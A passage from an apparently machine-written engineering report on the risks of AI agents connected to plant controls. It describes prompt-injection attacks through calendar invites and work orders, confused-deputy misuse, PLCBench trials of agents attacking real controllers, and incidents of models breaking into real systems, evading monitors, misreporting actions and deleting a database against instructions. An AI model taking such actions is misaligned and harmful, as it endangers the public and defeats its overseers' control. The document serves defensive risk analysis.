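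A faulty reading can use up all of this time, as it did in 2005 at the Buncefield depot north of London, where a petrol tank overflowed during a routine delivery by pipeline. The tank's level gauge had stuck, so the control room's screen did not show that the tank was still filling. EHS Journal's *Buncefield Process Safety Report* says the overfilling lasted about forty minutes and was followed by a huge explosion. UKOPA (2008), the association of British pipeline operators, records the resulting recommendation that similar sites have an automatic system to prevent overfilling, physically and electrically separate from the gauge operators use for normal filling. The water tank needs the same separation if its agent sees only the ordinary level sensor.

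### A layer-of-protection calculation

A layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will happen despite the safeguards. Engineers estimate how often an event that could start the accident occurs, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. They compare the result with a target.

The starting figure comes from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry. IEC (2003) requires analysts to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or 0.0876 times a year, unless engineers designed it to the standard's stricter rules. The 2016 second edition keeps this limit, as Kenexis confirms. The other figures in this example, including the target of 0.0001 overflows a year, are illustrative assumptions.

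| Event | Assumed figure | Running result, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The control system, including the agent, sends a dangerous flow | 0.0876 a year | 0.0876 |
| The operator fails to act on the high-level alarm | 1 in 10 | 0.00876 |
| The level trip fails to stop the pump | 1 in 20 | 0.000438 |

The result is about 0.00044 overflows a year, or roughly one every 2,300 years. That rate is more than four times the target. To meet the target with everything else unchanged, the trip can fail no more than about 1 time in 88.

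The standard groups safety functions into safety integrity levels (SIL). SIL 1 covers functions that reduce risk by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100, which includes both a trip that fails 1 time in 20 and one that fails 1 time in 88. A buyer who asks only for a "SIL 1 trip" could get the one that fails 1 time in 20, which doesn't meet the target.

The calculation is valid only if the safeguards are separate. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the British guidance that followed Buncefield, requires a layer of protection to be effective, independent of the other layers and of whatever started the accident, and possible to check and test. A layer that relies on an alarm also includes the operator, the screen and a working way to stop the pump, and there must be enough time to use them. If the ordinary control system delivers the alarm, analysts may claim at most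 a tenfold reduction in risk, so the 1 in 10 in the table is the most optimistic figure allowed.

Now suppose the agent misjudges the level, sends a flow of 70, and uses its alarm tool to hide the high-level alarm because the alarm looks false. One error has caused the accident and removed a safeguard against it, so the analyst has to delete the operator's row. That raises the estimate to 0.00438 overflows a year, ten times the earlier figure and about 44 times the target. To meet the target, the trip could fail no more than about 1 time in 876, which puts it in the SIL 2 band. Taking the alarm tool away from the agent would be much cheaper than making the trip that reliable.

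Operators can also become less reliable over time. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* warns analysts to look for operators who have come to rely on an "assist" function to tell them when to act, because they may be less reliable than the calculation assumes. Operators are likely to rely on an agent in this way after it has handled every fill correctly for six months. An agent may also change how the plant runs. If it fills the tank every night to use cheap electricity, the tank spends more hours nearly full, when a wrong flow setting would cause harm sooner.

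### Can a language model or an attacker have a failure rate?

Analysts cannot claim that ordinary control is more reliable than the 0.0876 figure, and any particular system may be less reliable. Marszal considers the figure very pessimistic for hardware because it implies that a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten failures a year, more than he thinks plants really have. He defends it partly because people can change ordinary control systems without the formal checks that apply to safety systems, so human error adds to the hardware failures.

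This argument applies even more strongly to an agent, whose instructions somebody can rewrite in a minute. The limit also covers the whole control system, so an agent does not get a separate allowance. If the agent sends 50 commands a day, or 18,250 a year, at most about 1 in 208,000 can be dangerous for the starting figure to hold, even if nothing else ever fails.

There is a case for estimating how often an agent will issue a dangerous command. Safety engineers already estimate human error this way, by multiplying how often someone performs a task by the probability of a mistake. They could estimate that probability for an agent by counting its dangerous commands in trials, although very rare errors would take a very large number of trials to detect.

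A failure rate measured in trials is less informative for a language model than for a valve. Valves of the same type wear out at different times, and their past failures are a fair guide to future ones. A model's errors are more like design faults, which recur whenever the same conditions trigger them. The IEC notes that many such systematic faults can only be assessed qualitatively.

Engineers rely on small changes in input producing small changes in output, but large generative models do not reliably behave this way (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, 2025). A maintenance note with slightly different wording could lead to a different command. An error rate measured on last month's notes may therefore not hold for next month's, and it may change again when the vendor updates the model.

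Multiplying the failure rates can also understate the risk when more than one layer uses AI. If one agent sends the flow setting and a second agent built on the same model checks it, the same misleading note may cause both to fail. Two agents that each fail 1 time in 100 might then fail together nearly that often, rather than the 1 time in 10,000 that multiplication gives.

When a plant needs a failure rate for an agent, it is safest to assume a deliberately bad one, such as one dangerous flow command a year. If the operator still fails 1 time in 10, the trip can fail at most 1 time in 1,000 to meet the target. The assumed rate shows how reliable the rest of the protection must be if the agent performs badly, but it is not an estimate of how the agent will perform. If the plant cannot afford a trip that reliable, it should limit what the agent can send.

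There is even less evidence for a yearly rate of attacks. An attack, unlike an equipment failure, can be timed for when the tank is at 95 and the operator is busy. Attackers can also cause several failures at once, so it is wrong to multiply the probabilities of those failures. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system that considers how likely attacks are, but it accepts qualitative judgements in place of numbers.

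It is more useful to ask which protections would still work after a successful attack. If an intruder controls the agent, the SCADA server and the alarms, only protections the intruder cannot reach will still work. With a float-switch trip wired directly to the pump's power supply, the tank overflows only if the switch fails, perhaps 1 time in 88. If the intruder can also disable the trip over the network, nothing prevents the overflow. A plant can make this comparison without estimating how often attacks happen, and it gives a clear reason to keep the trip off the network.

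### When a harmless command becomes dangerous in large numbers

A command that is harmless in one home can be dangerous when many homes carry it out at once. Switching on one 2-kilowatt heater has no noticeable effect on the power grid, but if 100,000 of them switch on at the same moment, demand jumps by 200 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized power station produces.

An electricity grid has to match supply and demand continuously. When demand jumps, the generators slow slightly and the grid's frequency falls until other power plants increase their output. The fall begins immediately, so no household could intervene in time. The effect is larger on a smaller grid. An extra 200 megawatts is 0.5% of demand on a grid that supplies 40,000 megawatts, but 20% on an island that uses 1,000.

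In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated attacks using many hijacked heaters and air conditioners. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak, a 1% increase in demand set off a chain of line failures that cut off 86% of the load. They estimated that the increase would take about 210,000 air conditioners. If each draws a kilowatt, together they draw 210 megawatts, close to the heaters' 200 megawatts.

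Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) responded to earlier research in *Not Everything Is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points and modelled its protective equipment in more detail. Switching many devices together could split the grid or cause it to automatically disconnect some customers, but the protective equipment prevented a complete blackout in a wide range of attacks. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) then showed in *MaDIoT 2.0* that an attacker who uses knowledge of the grid's state to choose when and where to strike can do more damage than one who switches devices at random.

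All three are simulations, differing mainly in how well the grid protects itself and how much the attacker knows. Huang and colleagues' result is the better guide to an accident, because agents that switch heaters together by mistake are not looking for the grid's weak points. But it is only partly reassuring, because automatic disconnection saves the grid by cutting power to some districts, perhaps on a cold evening when people need their heaters most.

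Such an accident could happen without an attacker. If 100,000 households use the same agent service and each agent waits for the cheap tariff that starts at 11 p.m., all the heaters may switch on within seconds. The agents may also act together at a bad time for the grid because they all respond to the same weather and prices.

An analysis of one home would never find this hazard, because the resident wants the agent to switch on the heater when the room is cold. The danger comes from the other 99,999 agents doing the same at once, which only the company that runs the service or the grid operator can see. The company therefore has to analyze all the homes together. It could then require a random delay of up to 30 minutes before each heater starts. Demand would rise by less than 7 megawatts a minute instead of 200 megawatts at once, and most residents would never notice the wait.

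## How attackers can use a connected agent

To overfill the tank, an attacker must send the pump's controller a high flow setpoint while the tank is nearly full. Without an agent, they would have to break into the control network and work out which value sets the flow. If the plant has connected an agent with a tool for setting the flow, they can try to make the agent send the setpoint instead. A captured agent (one that acts for an attacker) still uses the plant's own accounts and tools, so its commands look routine.

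### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in its data as an instruction, is possible because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in documents, but this learned behavior sometimes fails, and nothing enforces it the way a file system enforces permissions. The attacker doesn't need an account at the plant, only a way to get text into something the agent will read.

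Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that a calendar invitation can make an AI assistant operate devices in a home. They attacked Google's Gemini assistants, using only their own accounts and devices. The attacker sent the user an invitation with instructions in its title, which the assistant read when the user asked about upcoming events. When the user then thanked the assistant, it opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the invitation.

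Google had built a safeguard against this into Gemini, whose main model passes tasks to separate agents for the calendar, email and home devices. These agents cannot start one another, and each keeps its working data private. But the calendar agent returned the invitation's title to the main model, which then called the home agent. A plant that uses one agent to read documents and another to set flows has the same weakness if the first passes free text to the second.

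The attack depended on the invitation reaching the victim's calendar. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations automatically only from known senders, which keeps out strangers but not a colleague or former partner.

The study covers 14 attack scenarios, including deleting appointments and streaming video of the user, and rates 73% of the threats as high to critical. It rates likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks needed only a laptop, the victim's email address, a computing graduate's skills and less than a day's preparation, and they relied on something users do often. The average was 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". None of the six scores measures how often an attempt succeeds, so "very likely" means the attack is easy to try and needs few resources.

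The researchers informed Google in February 2025. Google asked for 90 days and introduced extra confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that looks for injected instructions. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working. Nassi and colleagues estimated that countermeasures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. The same invitations may well fail today, but the main model still has to read text that strangers wrote.

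*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides the video-streaming attack into stages. The invitation delivers the attacker's text, the text makes the model adopt a new role, and the model then does what the attacker wants. The attack skipped reconnaissance, the stage in which an attacker finds out what the assistant can do. This was possible because Google's assistants have much the same tools for everyone. Industrial plants differ more, so an attacker would probably need to learn which tools the agent has, or write text that makes the agent identify them.

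We can infer that the calendar result probably also applies to a plant, because an agent reads a work order the same way it reads an invitation. The risk depends on who can write the text the agent reads.

| What the agent at the tank might read | Who can put words into it |
|---|---|
| Work orders and fault reports | Staff, contractors and anyone who has taken over their accounts |
| Alarm text and names of measurements | Engineers who configure the SCADA system, or an intruder on it |
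| Manuals | The equipment maker, or whoever controls the site the file came from |
| Email and calendar entries | Anyone who knows the address |
| Customer complaints | The public |

A bare number from the level sensor cannot carry an instruction, but its label and any comment an engineer has attached to it can.

An attacker may be able to misuse an agent without giving it an instruction. For example, a false work order could say that a fire crew will draw heavily on the main at 8 p.m. and will need full flow. An agent that raises the flow to 70 in response has made a reasonable decision based on false information. Software that searches for injected commands would miss this work order because it doesn't contain one. A rule that blocks a flow of 70 when the water is above a certain level would prevent an overflow whether the attacker used an injected command or false information, provided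 the level reading is right.

An attack can continue after the harmful text is deleted if the agent has saved information from it. Gemini can store information about a user between conversations, and Nassi and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration that planted false information there. If the agent at the tank keeps notes on past jobs, an instruction from a work order in March could still influence it in June. Whoever cleans up after an injection has to check the agent's memory as well as the document.

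### Stolen credentials and the confused deputy

An agent needs credentials to use its tools, such as a token that lets a language-model program access a SCADA platform. An attacker who steals that token can send tool calls without involving the model, so the model's training and instructions give no protection. Agents' tokens are also useful to attackers because plants tend to keep them valid for a long time so that the agent doesn't stop overnight, and an agent can't enter a code from a phone as a second login check. Since the agent runs overnight, activity on its account at 3 a.m. doesn't look suspicious.

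Sometimes an attacker can ask the agent to act instead of stealing its credentials. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its broad permissions to carry out a request for someone who has fewer. Suppose a trainee at the water works may view the tank's level but not change the flow. The team uses a shared chat channel to talk to the agent, and the trainee asks it to fill the tank to 95. The agent sets the flow. The SCADA server accepts the command because the agent has permission, and the server has no information about who made the request.

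Even if the trainee means no harm, anyone who steals the trainee's password can now control the pump through the agent. The plant had given that account read-only access to limit the damage from such a theft. The SCADA log will show only that the agent changed the flow, so investigators will also need the chat records to find out who requested the change.

The calendar attack combined prompt injection with a confused deputy. Neither the sender of the invitation nor the calendar agent had permission to control the windows, but the home agent did, and it carried out the sender's request.

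Ordinary software has to check the permissions of the person making a request, because the model can't be relied on to notice an improper one. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which one model declined a task because it had no credentials, but a variant of the same model tuned for cybersecurity work carried it out. A model that refuses an improper request may therefore comply after an update or a change in its settings.

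### Compromised tools and vendor clouds

A tool server is usually written by an outside developer, and the plant installs the developer's updates. An attacker who breaks into the developer's update system can change what the tools do. The next version might report a tank level of 60 when the actual level is 95, or send a flow setting of 70 when the agent requested 20. An operator who reviews the agent's requests would find them sensible, because the tool server alters them after the agent sends them.

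Attackers can also inject prompts through tool descriptions, which developers write and the model reads to choose among its tools. If an attacker alters a description, the agent reads the injected prompt every time it loads its tools. Operators who carefully screen a plant's work orders may never check these descriptions, particularly if the server sends them again at each connection.

Cloud services put more companies between the operator and the pump. One may run the language model, another the agent, and a third the equipment maker's remote service. An attacker who breaks into any of them may be able to influence many customers' agents at once. For home devices, this could be worse than losing a single waterworks.

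If the agent company's cloud service applies the random delay that keeps 100,000 heaters from switching on together, an intruder who controls the service could also remove the delay and switch them all on at once. A delay built into each heater would still work after the break-in, as long as the cloud service can't change the heater's software.

A plant can also become connected to an agent through a contractor. Firms that install and maintain control systems often have remote access to them. If such a firm starts using an agent for remote support, the agent can reach the plant's controllers even though nobody at the plant connected it. The plant's contract may cover the firm's employees but not its software.

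### Unsanctioned agents in an engineer's session

An agent that an engineer has installed without approval has the same access as the engineer's logged-in session, which makes it very useful to an attacker. The engineer has already entered the password and the second-factor code, and the connected systems record the agent's actions under the engineer's name.

The attacker still has to get the agent to read their text, which may not be hard. The Next Web mentions a researcher who hijacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by asking it to summarise a page. Engineers often ask for summaries of manuals and forum posts. If one of these contains injected instructions, the agent reads them on a machine that may have the plant's dashboards open.

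In the calendar study, the Gemini assistant could start other apps on Android phones, and the researchers used this to make it open the video-call app Zoom and stream the victim to the attacker's meeting. The assistant's own tools did not include a camera feed, but Zoom already had permission to use the camera. On an engineer's laptop, an agent may be able to start the program that writes control logic to PLCs. It could then use that program to replace the rule that limits the pump's flow, which no flow-setting tool would let it do.

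So an unapproved agent may have more authority than the one the plant spent months assessing. The hazard analysis in the previous section started from a list of the agent's tools, but an unapproved agent has no such list because it can use whatever programs are on the laptop.

### From an accepted command to a lasting effect

An attacker who captures an agent can make it send commands, but those commands may not have the effect the attacker wants. Suppose the agent writes a higher speed directly to the drive of the tank's pump. The drive accepts it, but a moment later the PLC's program runs again, detects that the flow is above its setpoint and writes a lower speed, so the water level barely changes. If the agent instead raises the flow setpoint to 70, the PLC itself keeps the flow high until the level trip stops the pump.

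In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents get from the first kind of result to the second. They connected four real controllers, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, each to a simulated process. The simulated processes were a single tank, a heater, a vessel with both level and temperature to control, and a set of four linked tanks. This arrangement, called hardware in the loop, lets an agent attack a real controller without destroying any machinery.

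Each agent started with network access to one controller, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping the tank above 85% full. It could run programs and use public software for communicating with controllers. It had no information about which protocol the controller used, which stored values mattered or how the control program worked. It could take up to 100 actions within one hour. Each of the five models attempted every combination of controller and process three times, for 240 runs in total.

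The researchers scored each run from network traffic and the simulated process, ignoring the agent's own account of its results. They also ran every combination for an hour with no agent and confirmed that the process stayed out of the harmful range.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Wrote a value that the controller accepted | 141 |
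| Wrote to a value the process actually uses | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful goal for 30 seconds | 75 |

Almost every agent that could read from a controller could also write to it, but 62 of the 137 runs that changed a value in use never reached the lasting effect. In the four-tank process, many runs could not disturb the process enough, because the goal required one tank to be high while another stayed within a narrow band. The heater was easier to disturb, but its controls and protection counteracted the disturbance. Commands were accepted in 141 runs, nearly twice the number that achieved their goal, so counting accepted commands would have overstated the agents' success.

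GPT 5.5 reached the goal in 38 of its 48 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. The overall success rate of 31% is close only to Gemini's. The scoring counted refusals as failures, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean low ability. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, but all three times with only 9 of them.

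A lasting effect in this test also does not necessarily mean harm. In the single-tank process, the goal was a level above 85%, and the controller's protection started at 90%. At the water works, an ordinary fill to 90 cubic metres would meet that goal without hurting anyone. The result matters more because it shows that an attacker can act below a protective limit. Agents held the tank above 85% in 25 of the 34 runs in which they had changed a relevant value, and the protective logic did not prevent this because it was designed to act only at a higher level. An attacker could also keep the water tank at 94 cubic metres, below its level trip. This would do no damage in itself, but at full flow it would leave 6 minutes before an overflow instead of 20, and customers would depend on the trip alone if the operator were slow to respond.

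A captured agent that already has a working tool for setting the flow would have an advantage over the agents in PLCBench. Of the 240 runs, 98 ended before the agent had read anything, mostly because it could not work out how to communicate with the Beckhoff or Mitsubishi controller. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models a software controller with one common protocol, the models changed a value in use in all 60 runs and reached the goal in 30.

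In 90 matched pairs of runs, giving agents more measurements of the process also raised the share that turned a relevant write into a lasting effect, from 44% to 64%. Because this information is useful to an attacker, even a read-only agent can be a risk. Krans and Idzikowski found that most industrial agents so far only monitor and notify. A compromised agent of this kind cannot control equipment, but it could pass the plant's readings to an attacker who has another way to send commands, or leave a warning out of its reports.

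In other respects, the test was easier for the attacker than hijacking a real agent would be. The agents received the harmful goal as their assigned task, whereas an injected instruction has to compete with the operator's. They could also write and run their own programs, whereas a well-designed agent at the tank has only a few narrow tools. The processes were simulated, each with a single controller, and no operator could intervene. PLCBench did not test defences or equipment damage. It therefore estimates the chance that a model that accepts a harmful task and has access to a controller will complete the task in a laboratory. The chance that a poisoned work order makes a tank overflow also depends on whether the injection works and what the agent's tools permit.

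### Tests by companies that sell protection

In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), Booz Allen reported in October 2026 that AI models met every objective across eight scenarios in its isolated laboratory. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, the models reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They moved physical equipment and adapted when something blocked them.

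Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, says the 16 minutes also included moving the equipment. If they cover only reaching the control network, and an attacker then immediately sets the tank's flow to 70, a tank holding 80 overflows 36 minutes after the break-in. Finding the right setpoint would take more time. A captured agent with a flow-setting tool would not need those first 16 minutes, because the plant has already given it access to the pump.

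Eight successful scenarios also reveal little about the limits of the models' abilities, because results like these depend heavily on what the testers put in the laboratory. The month before, for example, Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on general hacking tasks. Every model scored near the maximum when the testers had planted the flaw, The Next Web reports, but all nine frontier models scored zero when they had to find a genuine flaw that nobody had shown them in a large piece of widely used software.

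Booz Allen (2026) published those September results in the press release that introduced Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against AI attackers, so the firm had a reason to make the threat sound urgent. However, it also reported the zero, which a purely promotional study could have left out.

Forescout, which sells security products for networks that include plant equipment, tested Claude on a controller in September 2026. The researchers already had a working attack on one WAGO controller, and they asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model on their bench so that they could run their own code on it without a password. No utility took part in the test, although news coverage linked it to recent attacks on water utilities.

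Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the controller but couldn't take control of it. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, pointed it to the relevant part of the controller's software and steered it away from dead ends. The final stage took eight and a half hours and cost $535.74 in model use. After that, Claude produced two working versions of the attack in 12 minutes. The researchers then asked for a more elaborate version that would let them control the device remotely, and one of Claude's attempts permanently damaged the controller.

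Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI needed a researcher's help "to focus on what to exploit and how". Forescout also concedes that the same person might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. A success rate can't be estimated from one success on one controller, and the test involved software flaws rather than the permitted commands a captured agent would send. The test does show how an attacker's agent can go beyond the attacker's plan. If an agent destroyed the controller at the water works, the pump could stay stopped until someone replaced the controller, even if the attacker only wanted to look around.

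A third company, Frenos, tested only planning. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked for the steps to reach specific objectives. In 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded between 17.9% and 31.9% of the time. The test involved no equipment, so a successful plan doesn't correspond to any of the stages in PLCBench. A plan to raise the pump's speed might look complete and still fail because the PLC lowers the speed again.

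All three companies gain business when plant owners are worried. Their findings are still worth considering, since they have equipment and experience that few universities can match, and Forescout published several details that make its result less impressive. This commercial interest is more likely to affect which tests they run and which number they put in the headline. Readers can partly correct for this by checking for the models' names, the number of attempts, the failures and the amount of human help. Forescout reports most of these, but Frenos did not name its models, so nobody else can repeat its comparison.

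PLCBench deserves the most weight of these tests because it is university research that names the models and reports where each attempt stopped, although academics also benefit from striking results. Companies that sell assistants, unlike security firms, have an interest in playing down the risks. That may be why Google called attacks "theoretical" even though they had opened someone's windows.

### What real attackers are doing with AI

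Attackers are already using AI against plant equipment, though the clearest evidence concerns their own AI tools. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned American plant owners in August about attackers' AI-generated scripts. The scripts look like ordinary monitoring tools, but they can read and change a controller's memory and program. The attackers search for controllers that are exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks.

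The five agencies believe the attackers are probably exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption. They say physical damage could follow, but report none from this campaign. The advisory doesn't cover any agent that a plant had connected, so it is evidence of what attackers want and can build, but not of how often they take over agents.

The PLCBench results are more relevant outside the laboratory because the Siemens controller in that test belongs to the S7-300 series, which is on the agencies' list. All 60 runs against it got at least as far as reading data, and GPT 5.5 reached its goal in all 12 of its attempts. The list also includes Siemens safety controllers. A plant that relies on one of these to stop the pump has to protect it from the same attackers as the ordinary PLC.

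In January 2026, an intrusion at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, came closer to a plant's controls. Here too, the attackers supplied the AI tools, which they used extensively. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the security firm Dragos examined the threat to the utility's control systems and found that the intruders had used Claude.

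Attackers can also get in without an agent. Shortly before Forescout's test, suspected Iran-linked hackers attacked water and wastewater utilities in 12 American states. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they changed passwords and left some operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities briefly suspended water service or dealt with sewage floods. Forescout notes that attackers don't need sophisticated methods when a controller is directly reachable from the internet. A plant with such a controller should fix that exposure before it addresses the risks from its agent. After that, the agent may become the easier way in, because it is one of the few things on the office side with permission to reach the pump.

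A connected agent can also make other attacks harder to spot. The agencies advise owners to look for unfamiliar scripts on engineers' computers, changes to controllers without a matching work order, and activity at odd hours that looks automated. A legitimate agent may produce all of these signs. For example, it may write a short script to read the tank's level, or fill the tank at night when electricity is cheap. Security staff who don't know about the agent will investigate it as an intruder. After several of these false alarms, they may assume the agent caused the next alert too, even if an attacker did. They therefore need a record of which agents are running, on which machines, and what each normally sends.

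## How an agent can cause harm while trying to do its job

Even without an attacker, an agent can overfill a tank by making a mistake while carrying out an operator's request. Different mistakes can lead to the same harmful command, and a check that catches one mistake may miss another.

### Mistakes about facts, devices and instructions

A language model can produce a plausible number when it has no real one. Suppose the agent requests the tank's level and the SCADA server doesn't respond. The agent writes that the tank holds 60, a normal value for that time of day, and sets the flow to 70. If the tank actually holds 95, it overflows in five minutes.

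Agents also report actions they did not take. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant at a South Korean energy institute. In one run, an agent reported five setpoint changes, although it had sent none for 3 hours and 10 minutes. The agent at the tank could likewise report that it has returned the flow to 10 when the flow is still 20. An operator who trusts the report has no reason to check the screen, and a tank holding 90 overflows an hour later.

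A faulty sensor can mislead an agent just as badly. Suppose the level sensor sticks at 80 during a fill to 90. After an hour at a flow of 20, the tank holds 90, but the agent still reads 80. It concludes that the flow is too low and raises it to 70, and the tank overflows ten minutes later. A careful operator would realise that 10 cubic metres of water can't have vanished and would suspect the sensor. An agent can make the same check, but it won't necessarily do so.

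Operators often know which readings to distrust. At the Korean plant, one humidity sensor reads too high, and others are unreliable in the very dry air the plant usually produces. A status flag can also show normal operation during an abnormal cycle. Joo and Kim tested whether such knowledge helps agents on nine tasks replayed from the plant's records. Agents that received a written description of the plant avoided the most tempting misjudgement about 20 percentage points more often. Agents used lessons from past incidents when the prompt included them, but seldom when they had to search the operating journal. A plant should therefore put known faults in the agent's instructions rather than rely on the agent to look them up.

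An agent can send a setpoint in the wrong unit because controllers often store the setpoint as a number and give its unit only in the documentation. Suppose an operator asks for 20 cubic metres an hour and the agent sends 20 to a PLC that expects litres per second. That equals 72 cubic metres an hour, so the pump runs at its maximum of 70. A rule that rejects any number above 20 would allow this command because the number sent is 20.

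An agent can also send the right number to the wrong device. If the waterworks has two tanks with similar names, the agent might read the level of the emptier tank and then raise the flow into the fuller one. Both tool calls are valid, so neither produces an error message.

An instruction can be ambiguous even when it sounds clear. Suppose the tank holds 90 cubic metres, 10 short of full, with an inflow of 20 cubic metres an hour, and the operator types "cut it by 10". The operator means 10 cubic metres an hour, which would match the outflow and hold the level steady. An agent that takes it to mean 10% sets the inflow to 18, and the tank overflows an hour and a quarter later. ASD's ACSC lists misinterpreting intentions as a common risk when a task is ambiguous or poorly defined.

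Sometimes the agent understands the goal but reaches it in a way the operator would have forbidden, as the gym agent did. If an operator asks for a night without alarms, the agent could meet the request by keeping the level steady or by using its alarm tool to hide the high-level alarm. It has a stronger incentive to hide the alarm when it can't repair the cause, such as a leaking valve.

When several agents work together, a partial failure can lead one agent to invent an output that the next accepts as true, according to ASD's ACSC. Suppose a forecasting agent loses its data connection and invents an evening demand of 60 cubic metres an hour. The agent controlling the tank sets the inflow to 60 to match. Customers actually draw 10, so a tank holding 80 cubic metres, with room for 20 more, overflows in 24 minutes. The second agent reasoned correctly from the false forecast, so its log will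 contain a sensible explanation for the command.

### Mistaking real systems for a simulation

An agent can also be wrong about whether its commands have real effects. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits.

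Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model then used to enter the company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation and treated scanners that installed the package as scripted actors in the exercise.

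The model could recognise evidence that the systems were real when it saw each piece separately. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident on its own to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When the model saw stronger signs of a real system just before committing to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of replays, about the same share as without the extra evidence. Only an explicit notice that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original attack route every time. In 22% of the replays with that notice, the model looked for a simulated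 way to upload the package instead.

Reminders also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when that message came three turns earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company, whose name was nearly the same as the fictional target's, but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. Signs that the company was real did not change the model's behaviour, but a banner forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the company's systems from about 69% to 23%.

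In two of the incidents, the agent attacked other systems after losing access to its target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried seven more times and meanwhile broke into a third party's systems. An internal research model attacked neighbouring machines on the network after its target shut down. When Anthropic replayed that case with a command for ending the task without penalty, the model used it within four turns every time. An agent at a water works that finds the valve jammed may also be less likely to improvise if it has an accepted way to report that it can't finish.

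In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness.

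These results may not generalise, because Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had removed the usual safeguards against hacking. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models always described their surroundings as simulated before doing so, and this time they were right, so the 30% rate is weak evidence of what they would do to a real system.

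The incidents matter for industrial plants because engineers deliberately make simulators resemble the real plant. A simulator may use the same measurement names, screens and type of controller. The models in Anthropic's tests had certificates, payment pages and company names as evidence that they were on the real internet. An agent connected to a tank may have only level and flow readings and a list of tools, all of which look the same in a good simulator.

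Suppose engineers ask the agent to send a flow of 70 to a simulated tank holding 95, to test its level trip. Later, someone connects the agent to the live SCADA server but forgets to remove the instruction saying the tank is simulated. If the agent repeats the test, the real tank will overflow in five minutes unless its own trip works. Even if an operator mentions wet ground near the tank, the agent might continue, because it could take the comment as part of the simulation.

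Putting "LIVE PLANT" in every tool result might help, since explicit, recent notices worked best in Anthropic's replays, but nobody appears to have tested this on plant equipment. It is safer to give an agent under test no route to the real pump. Anthropic likewise believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

Another AI model may not catch the mistake. Anthropic checked its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, against the incidents and found that they would not have flagged Mythos 5, because its reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A monitor that checked only the flow setpoint and an independent level reading would not have had this weakness.

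### Agents that damaged live software

In July 2025, an agent from the programming platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying out the product. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the live data.

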